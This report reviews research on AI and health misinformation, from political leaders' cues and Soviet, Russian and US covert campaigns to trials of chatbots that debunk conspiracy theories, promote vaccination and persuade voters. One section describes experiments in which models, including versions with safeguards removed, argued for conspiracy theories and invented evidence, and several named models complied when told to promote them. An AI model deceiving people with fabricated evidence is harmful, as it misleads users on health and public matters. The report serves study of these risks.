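Political leaders reach larger audiences than anonymous accounts do. Budak and colleagues point out that television is still Americans' main source of news, and that false claims which reach a broad public often start with politicians and spread through mainstream reporting.

Supporters also treat a leader's position as a quick cue to what people like them should think. In early 2021, Pink, Chu and colleagues tested this on unvaccinated Republicans for *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse the COVID-19 vaccine reported vaccination intentions about 6% higher than those who saw a neutral message, and 7% higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it.

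*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an endorsement from Donald Trump would increase vaccination itself. In October 2021 the researchers spent about $100,000 showing YouTube users in randomly chosen counties a 27-second video of Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine. Counties that received the advertisements recorded an average of 103 more vaccinations each than those that did not, or about 104,000 more in total. The statistical evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about one time in ten. If the estimate is right, the campaign cost about a dollar per additional vaccination and relied on a speaker the audience already trusted rather than on new technology.

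Leaders cannot get their supporters to accept every position. A crowd in Alabama booed Trump in August 2021 for recommending the vaccine. Simon and Altay cite research showing that people stop following their party when its position departs too far from their own interests or views, and that they respond to arguments even while following it. A leader may therefore find it easier to deepen supporters' doubts about a vaccine than to reverse them later.

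Leaders can also do harm without persuading anyone. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues estimated in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008) that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Most of those patients were never offered treatment.

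In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) became the source of a disputed claim about vaccines. The agency had long told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. It rewrote its web page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change.

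The new wording depends on a demand that no study can meet. Researchers can never rule out an effect entirely, but they can show that any effect must be very small. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 650,000 Danish children. Those who had received the vaccine were slightly less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not, and the data were compatible with an increase in risk of at most about 2%. That vaccine is not given in the first months of life, but another Danish study, of 1.2 million children, found no increase in autism from the aluminium in early childhood vaccines.

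The change at the CDC shows why sceptics think the focus on AI is misplaced. Parents can now read doubts about the vaccine schedule on the CDC's own website, where a propagandist would once have had to forge a page. Fact-checkers can no longer settle the argument by citing the agency. Simon and Altay explain that people accept surprising facts about geology or physics because they trust experts and see that the experts agree. Parents whose paediatrician contradicts the CDC can no longer rely on that agreement.

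### Three campaigns before generative AI

Governments ran covert health disinformation campaigns long before they could generate text with AI. In July 1983, the KGB placed an anonymous letter in *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet Indian newspaper, claiming that American military scientists had created AIDS. A Soviet weekly revived the story in 1985, and an East German biophysicist, Jakob Segal, made it look scientific. *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (Boghardt, 2009) describes how the story went on to appear in dozens of countries and languages. The Soviet campaign therefore spread widely with a few forged or sympathetic sources, and it mainly needed time and contacts.

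Its effect on health is much less clear. In a telephone survey of 500 African Americans, Bogart and Thorburn (2005) found that about a quarter believed a government laboratory had produced AIDS. Among men, stronger belief in such theories went with less consistent condom use. Their paper, *Are HIV/AIDS conspiracy beliefs a barrier to HIV prevention among African Americans?*, cannot show where the beliefs came from. Many respondents knew about Tuskegee and might have suspected the government even without the KGB's campaign. Men who already disliked condoms might also have found the theories attractive.

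Russian accounts later joined the American argument about vaccines. *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018) examined tweets from July 2014 to September 2017. Accounts that investigators had identified as Russian trolls (people posing as ordinary users) tweeted about vaccination more often than average users did, and they took both sides. Among posts with the hashtag #VaccinateUS, which the researchers linked to the Russian operation, 43% favoured vaccines and 38% opposed them. The researchers concluded that the operators wanted to inflame the argument and make the scientific consensus look uncertain.

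They did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A later study suggests that automated accounts, at least, had little reach. Dunn, Surian and colleagues (2020), in *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information*, followed about 53,000 active American Twitter users for almost three years. The median user could have seen 757 posts about vaccines, none from a bot. The study does not cover troll accounts run by people, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that fake accounts were driving the debate.

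The United States also ran a covert campaign during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the Reuters investigation *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (Bing and Schectman, 2024) traced to the American military. From 2020 to mid-2021, fake accounts posing as Filipinos disparaged China's face masks, test kits and Sinovac vaccine, the first vaccine available in the Philippines. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the operators told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden. Reuters identified at least 300 of the accounts on Twitter, now X.

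Vaccination in the Philippines was slow in the first half of 2021, but Reuters did not establish that the accounts had caused this. Doses were scarce, and Filipinos had a recent reason to be wary of vaccines. In 2017, after hundreds of thousands of Filipino schoolchildren had received a dengue vaccine, its manufacturer announced that the vaccine could make later infections worse in people who had not had dengue before vaccination. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2019) found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, before the American operation began.

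Few researchers have tried to estimate the effect of such campaigns across countries. Wilson and Wiysonge (2020), in *Social media and vaccine hesitancy*, used experts' ratings of how much foreign disinformation each country faced. A one-point rise on the five-point scale was associated with a fall in average vaccination coverage of about two percentage points a year. If foreign disinformation caused the fall, the sceptics have underestimated its effect. But foreign governments may target countries that are already unstable, where clinics and public trust would be deteriorating anyway.

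These campaigns show that states could mislead people in many countries without AI. Nobody collected evidence at the time on whether the campaigns changed what people did about their health, so it is a mistake to infer harm from the large number of posts or to infer no effect from the lack of proof.

### What newer AI might change

Much of the sceptics' evidence concerns one-way messages such as advertisements, articles and posts, but a chatbot can argue back. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them as entirely speculative. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

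Simon and Altay suggested in 2025 that AI might persuade best when the facts support its argument. A January 2026 study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, makes that suggestion harder to rely on.

Sceptics have since moved their argument away from whether AI can persuade. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that it can, but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Participants in the experiments agreed to talk to a chatbot and were paid to do so, whereas a parent who gets an unsolicited message can delete it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not carry over outside the lab, but warns that AI's current persuasive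 ability is surprisingly hard to measure.

The weakness in this reply is that people now choose to give chatbots their attention, and many ask them about health. Propagandists don't need to win these users' attention, but they must corrupt a chatbot's answers or control the company that runs it. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) share the sceptics' general outlook but warn that governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology. They also expect AI to help groups with few resources more than it helps established powers. A small health-conspiracy group might gain more from it than a state that already employs hundreds of writers. States can benefit too. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, one Russian operation produced more with AI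 and remained as believable as before.

The pessimists' best reply to the argument about history is that distrust makes AI content more effective. People in a town with a good clinic may reject a story about foreign doctors harvesting organs, while people in a town that soldiers have looted may believe it. If the harm requires both the distrust and the story, it makes little sense to ask which matters more, but it is still useful to ask which has changed. In eastern Congo the distrust is decades old and the rumours spread by word of mouth, so AI is not needed to explain the burned tent. AI could still supply new rumours faster, in more languages, or with a forged recording that seems to confirm them.

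Officials can also add to the distrust by using AI badly. In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worried less about manipulated voters than about governments and news organisations losing public trust by using AI carelessly. A health ministry that answered frightened callers with an unreliable chatbot would give them a real example of neglect to tell others about.

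Better clinics and an honest account of past abuses would weaken rumours, whether people or AI made them, whereas removing AI content would leave the grievances in place. But a health ministry cannot repair decades of neglect in the first weeks of an outbreak, and it may have to answer a forged recording the day it appears, even if distrust is the main reason people believe it.

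## The case that AI can strengthen the public response

Health agencies usually answer false claims with a leaflet or web page that gives every reader the same reply. Someone who believes that a drug company released the coronavirus on purpose may be relying on a leaked email, a patent and a nurse's remark, and a general leaflet will probably address none of them. Optimists about AI think this mismatch explains much of the past failure to correct such beliefs. A chatbot can answer each of a person's reasons, and can do so for many people at once.

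### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this optimism goes back to an experiment published in *Science* in September 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a single statement. Participants rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who leaned towards believing it continued.

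They then talked with GPT-4 Turbo, knowing that it was an AI. For a randomly chosen 60%, the model had their reasons and rating, and tried to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The rest discussed a neutral topic, to show how much ratings would change without persuasion. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, after which everyone rated the statement again.

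Belief fell by about 20% among people whose theory the AI had argued against. In the original analysis of the first of two experiments, 27% of them dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. Most were therefore less confident but had not given up the theory. The effect had not faded after ten days or after two months. The conversations also reduced belief in theories about COVID-19, by about 12 points.

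Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a sense of control. If that were right, evidence would do almost nothing to change them. These results suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons for believing. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, the effect survived most changes to how the conversation worked. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that it also held when people thought the AI was human. A well-informed nurse might therefore do as well as a chatbot, but few nurses can recall the evidence on every theory a patient might bring up.

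The exact figures in the Science paper were hard to reproduce, and in 2026 the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers while editors evaluate a problem. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In their corrected files, released in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the samples are smaller, at 748 and 1,346 people, but belief still falls by about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, whose research on exposure to misinformation supports the sceptics, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

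### The first days after an event

Old conspiracy theories are easier to answer because people have spent years collecting evidence against them. But when an outbreak begins, rumours spread before anyone knows much. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested a similar situation in politics. They ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The experiments had 472 and 1,042 adult participants respectively, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked with an AI that argued against those views, some read a sheet of the known facts, and the rest discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

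In both experiments, the AI's arguments lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation, roughly half the effect on older theories. They also lowered it by about 6 points more than the fact sheet did. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging patience, asking questions and recommending credible sources. A health worker could use much the same approach in the first days of an outbreak.

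The conversations had less effect on trust in officials. They did not raise trust in the official account of the Trump shooting, and after Kirk's death they raised it, but not significantly more than the fact sheet did. Evidence that the effect carries over to later events is also mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had heard the AI's arguments were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a Michigan church, but it did lower general conspiracy beliefs by about 3 points a month later, on a scale that included the idea that somebody deliberately engineers disease outbreaks.

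### Chatbots compared with leaflets

A person can doubt a conspiracy theory and still not go to the clinic. Vaccination trials come closer to measuring the behaviour that matters in an epidemic, and several of them compared a chatbot with what health agencies already offer.

For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure. Some parents received no message. Others spent at least three minutes reading their government's material or talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and another gave short, conversational replies.

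Immediately afterwards, every group of parents that had received material or talked with a chatbot was more willing to vaccinate than the group that had received nothing, and the government material had the largest effect. After 45 days, only the government material still had an effect, which was small. No group reported more vaccinations than the group that had received nothing. The trial could have missed a modest rise in vaccination, because it recruited fewer people than planned and 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment.

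The chatbot did slightly better in a larger trial. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025 who had an unvaccinated child or no children yet. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking with GPT-4 Turbo raised their intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and a CDC brochure raised it by 8.0 points. For daughters, the increases were 7.7 and 5.5 points. Chance could explain the differences between chatbot and brochure, although the chatbot more often produced increases of over 30 points. The researchers measured only intentions, not whether children were vaccinated.

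A chatbot did better than a fact sheet about an assassination but not better than a leaflet about the HPV vaccine. This may be because parents' worries about the vaccine are few and familiar, so a good leaflet already answers most of them, while conspiracy believers' reasons vary much more. If so, a chatbot would help most where a health ministry has no good leaflet yet, as in the first days of a new outbreak.

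The evidence on COVID-19 vaccines is similarly modest. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month study of 177 hesitant adults in Hong Kong. Over five weeks, half of them took an online course with a chatbot that encouraged them to talk through their doubts, and the others received links to government websites. The course had no significant effect on hesitancy, the main outcome, but it increased people's stated readiness to have the vaccine and their trust in the government, at least at first. The researchers measured attitudes rather than vaccination.

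### Trials that counted vaccinations

The most encouraging result comes from China, where most families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes. Parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of them had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received only the usual local promotion.

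That is about 53 more vaccinations or bookings for every 1,000 parents. Most were bookings, since only 1.3% of the girls in the chatbot group had received a dose, compared with 0.1% of the others. The researchers did not follow the families long enough to learn how many kept their appointments.

The chatbot led to more bookings but did not make parents more willing to vaccinate than the comparison group. About three quarters were already willing when the trial began. Nearly half of the parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. Parents asked the chatbot most often about safety and side effects, which made up about a quarter of their questions. They also asked about cost, availability and how to book. The chatbot may therefore have worked mainly by helping willing parents take the next step. In an epidemic, this could help people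 who want a vaccine but don't know where to get it more than people who think the vaccine is a plot.

*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over who could have the vaccine free. One group was contacted four times over three months by a chatbot that combined scripted, tailored messages with AI that answered questions. More people in this group were vaccinated than in a comparison group, which received standard material through a chatbot that did not answer questions. This suggests that a more personal, responsive chatbot can increase vaccination, though the study cannot separate the effect of the tailored messages from that of the answers.

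In both successful trials, people had access to the chatbot beyond a single sitting. It contacted the older people in Hong Kong repeatedly. Parents in China could return to it for two weeks, although they typically logged in only once, for about three minutes. Neither trial compared the chatbot with a leaflet. None of the trials dealt with the vaccination of babies or toddlers, so the results may not hold for parents deciding about the measles vaccine.

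### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

Persuasive AI might favour the truth, since true claims usually have better evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026; first released in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and in three of the experiments the researchers allowed the model to lie.

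A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards had almost the same effects. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour through aircraft trails rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Participants also rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it argued for their theory.

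These results count against the hope that truth has a built-in advantage in a conversation. They are relevant to vaccination because the participants were undecided, as many hesitant parents are. But other results in the same paper are more encouraging. Arguments against a theory were more than twice as likely as arguments for it to shift someone's belief by 40 points or more. When another AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about aircraft trails ended at 10%.

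However, the corrections came within minutes, and the researchers had a record of every false claim the participant had heard. A health ministry countering a propagandist's chatbot would have neither advantage.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them lowered it by 11. It sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. The last experiment tested four leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

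A developer can build a model that resists promoting conspiracy theories. This protects people who use that model, but a propagandist can choose another one. A model can also mislead with true statements. Suppose a country vaccinates a million elderly people, of whom about one in 1,000 would die in any given week anyway. About 1,000 of them would die within a week of the injection even if the vaccine were perfectly safe. A chatbot could frighten people by stating that number and leaving out the normal death rate.

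The researchers also asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, that proportion rose by no more than 9 points with any of the models. People may be more cautious about repeating a shocking claim in public than about believing it in private. The researchers did not test behaviour on real social media, but if people acted the same way there, a propagandist's chatbot would persuade people who then did little to spread the message.

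### Ordinary health questions

About a third of American adults have asked a chatbot about their health, most of them outside any experiment. They may be easier to help than people whom a health agency has to approach, because they have already asked a question.

Whether this helps depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In the October 2025 vaccine trial, a second AI model with web search checked all 15,559 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 0.4% of them, about 60, as medically inaccurate. That is a very low error rate, although the second model could share some of the first one's mistakes. The setting was also favourable, because the researchers had told GPT-4 Turbo to encourage a vaccine that scientists have studied for years.

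Chatbots have done worse with false news claims. They repeated more than a quarter of those in NewsGuard's January 2026 test, probably in part because fewer reliable pages covered those claims. Users also make mistakes that accuracy scores don't measure. For example, the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide may have asked a question whose answer was correct for some other purpose.

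People may not notice when a chatbot's answer is wrong. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them misinformation. Tools for checking its answers made them more sceptical. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move both towards and away from a conspiracy theory, so greater trust in chatbots will help public health only if their answers are sound.

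### Finding rumours early

Health ministries need to know about a rumour before they can answer it, and AI could help by searching public posts for claims about an outbreak and passing them to staff. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, an article republished in July 2026, describes a program that identified COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter and agreed with human fact-checkers about 90% of the time.

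A program that classifies 90% of posts correctly can still flag mostly harmless ones, because most posts are not misinformation. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts contain a false health claim and that the program classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would flag 90 of the false claims but also 990 harmless posts, so only about one flagged post in twelve would contain a false claim. This would still help, since staff would have 1,080 posts to read instead of 10,000, but they would have to read them before a health ministry acted.

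New outbreaks are also where such programs are weakest. Dorsaf Sallami, a researcher at McGill University, notes that developers usually train them on posts from particular periods, topics or platforms. A program trained on COVID-19 rumours might miss a story about Ebola burial teams. Large language models are more flexible, but they sometimes invent answers when information is scarce, and some cannot search for current news. They may therefore be more useful for detecting when a claim suddenly starts spreading than for judging whether it is true. Neither kind of program can detect a rumour spread only by word of mouth, as many were in eastern Congo, unless a health worker writes it down.

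### Whether believers would talk to a chatbot

Sceptics point out that people in experiments have already agreed to talk to a chatbot, and this objection applies to correction as much as to propaganda. Someone who is certain that health agencies are hiding the truth may never open a chatbot that a health agency offers. If a conversation lowered belief by 15 points but only one believer in 20 agreed to have it, average belief among all believers would fall by less than one point.

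Committed believers can change their minds if they talk to an AI. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. Belief fell most among the strongest believers, although they also had the furthest to fall. In the *Science* experiments, the effect was smaller among people with little trust in AI or in institutions, and among those who said their theory was extremely important to them, for whom it was about 6 points. These people are probably the least likely to accept an invitation to talk.

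Dropout rates in the vaccine trials give some indirect evidence about whether people avoid chatbots. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, about 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot opened the survey but left before answering the main question, compared with 3% of those assigned to government material. The parents who left were slightly more hesitant to begin with. But in the larger American trial, as many people dropped out with the brochure as with the chatbot, and far fewer dropped out when the AI talked about something else. Some people may be avoiding the subject of vaccines rather than the chatbot.

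Who offers a chatbot probably also affects whether people use it. In the Chinese trial, class teachers recruited the parents, 85% of those they approached took part, and at least 81% of the parents given the chatbot used it. Use was about as high in rural counties as in Shanghai. Most of these parents were already willing to vaccinate, and they had little reason to distrust their child's teacher. Residents of Mongbwalu who saw Ebola responders as outsiders pursuing their own interests might see the responders' chatbot the same way. They would be more likely to try one offered by a local nurse or pastor.

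## How strongly AI-generated messages persuade

Most experiments on how well AI-generated messages persuade people concern politics, and their results range from almost no effect to shifts of more than 20 percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how they got people to pay attention.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can turn people against a rule requiring children to get the measles vaccine to attend school. They recruit 2,000 adults, who rate their support for the rule from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). Half of them, chosen at random, talk with a chatbot that argues against the rule. The other half, the comparison group, talk with a chatbot about gardening. Everyone then rates their support again.

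If support averages 50 in the comparison group and 60 in the group that received AI messages, the persuasion effect is 10 points. Researchers need a comparison group because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and because news of an outbreak might change everyone's opinion during the study. The result also depends on what the comparison group does. A chatbot might raise support by 10 points compared with a chat about gardening, but by only two compared with a good leaflet.

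Chance also affects the result, because the computer may happen to put more persuadable people in one group. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If people's ratings typically lie about 28 points from the average, the interval in this example runs from about 7.5 to 12.5 points. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from about 2 to 18. If an interval includes zero, there may have been no effect.

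The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations to compare studies that use different scales. Here, 10 points is 0.36 standard deviations. They may also contact people again weeks later, because a change of opinion after a conversation can fade within days.

The number of people who change sides because of a 10-point effect depends on where they started. Suppose that 1,000 parents' ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the chatbot lowers every rating by 10 points. The 100 parents who started between 50 and 60 move from support to opposition, so 10% change sides. If 900 parents instead start below 20 or above 80, and the other 100 are spread evenly in between, only about 17 start between 50 and 60, so the same effect changes the side of fewer than 2%.

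### Articles and posts

One of the earliest tests of AI against human propagandists was *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* by Goldstein and colleagues. It showed Americans a real propaganda article, an article on the same theme by GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020), or no article. Of those who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim the propaganda promoted, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's. Even a model that is now very old was therefore nearly as persuasive as human propagandists. But the claims were mostly about American conduct abroad, which many readers had probably never thought about. A parent who has already discussed a vaccine with a doctor should be harder to persuade.

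Spitale and colleagues tested health claims more directly. As *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes, they showed 697 people in five countries true and false tweets on subjects including vaccines and COVID-19, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3. People recognised about 92% of the false tweets written by humans and 89% of those written by GPT-3. They could not tell which tweets came from GPT-3. This shows that AI can write believable falsehoods, but the study did not measure whether reading them changed anyone's opinion.

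AI has also done well at writing accurate health messages. In *Working With AI to Persuade*, Americans rated GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages as more effective than the CDC's. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reviews work by Ji and Zhang, who found that people thought AI-written corrections of health misinformation were better argued and more moving than human-written ones, but came from a less credible source. Both results are ratings of how good the messages seemed, which can overstate how well they work.

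*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or about half a point in the measles example, and chance could explain it. Results varied widely between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result fairly summarizes what AI could do until early 2025, but in later comparisons AI has done better than people.

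These experiments used text. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 experts, who rated video deepfakes as the most threatening kind of AI disinformation overall. For health, they rated text as more threatening than video, audio or images, possibly because health misinformation reaches people mainly in writing. These ratings are opinions about danger and don't show how much a video of an invented doctor changes what a viewer believes.

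### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compares how much AI conversations and single AI-written messages change people's opinions, using experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10.5.

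The researchers found that larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in their initial training. Later training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points even though they were probably the same size.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and this model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could use the same method without a leading company's permission or access to its best model.

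The most effective instruction, which told the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

More persuasive chatbots were less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of the chatbots' claims to be mostly accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It probably ran short of true claims and made false ones instead. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by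 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Telling a model to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested a similar instruction on models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. These figures are changes in the share of people on the chatbot's side of an issue, so they are not comparable with points on a 100-point scale. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

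### Voters in three countries

People who already have a preferred candidate should be harder to persuade than people with a loose opinion about a policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports a test of this before the 2024 American presidential election. About 2,300 Americans talked for around six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (Petrova, *AI can change political opinions*, 2025). The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters less.

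The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The chatbots moved supporters of the rival candidate by about 10 points. The effect was smaller in the United States, where voters had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris and few were undecided. Chatbots also had large effects on opinions about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject few people had thought much about.

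This difference matters in epidemics. Many parents have had an opinion about the measles vaccine for years, so persuading them may be more like changing minds about Trump. A vaccine against a new disease is more like the ballot measure, because hardly anyone has a view on it before the outbreak. A persuasive chatbot could do the most good or harm in the weeks when people are still making up their minds.

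### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in experiments with 6,923 British participants and models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Members of the public discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human who could win money for being persuasive. The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Some then spent another eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them.

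| Persuader | Average effect on opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after studying the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with human persuaders. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

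The AI did better largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters who had studied it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This limits what a propagandist can gain from AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine may read several long replies. In a parenting group, a fake parent who answered every worry within a second with 300 words would look suspicious, and one who wrote like a normal member would lose much of the AI's advantage. The operator could still run thousands of such accounts, but the gain would come from the number of messages rather than from how persuasive each one was.

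### Fitting the message to the person

Pessimists expect AI to become more persuasive by learning about each reader. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, one of the studies in the meta-analysis, gave this idea some support by finding that GPT-4 did better than human opponents in online debates when it had facts about the other person, such as their age and politics. However, the comparison involved only 300 people.

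In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation far more thoroughly. They told some chatbots each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with details such as age, party and ideology, or used those details to choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. If opinions were spread evenly across the scale, a shift of 0.43 points would move about four people in every 1,000 from one side to the other.

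These chatbots could all respond to what people wrote, so the experiments show only that personal data add little once a person is explaining their own objections. They do not show how much such data would help with a one-way message or with deciding whom to contact. A campaign against a vaccine might gain more from finding parents who are already anxious than from rewording its message for each of them.

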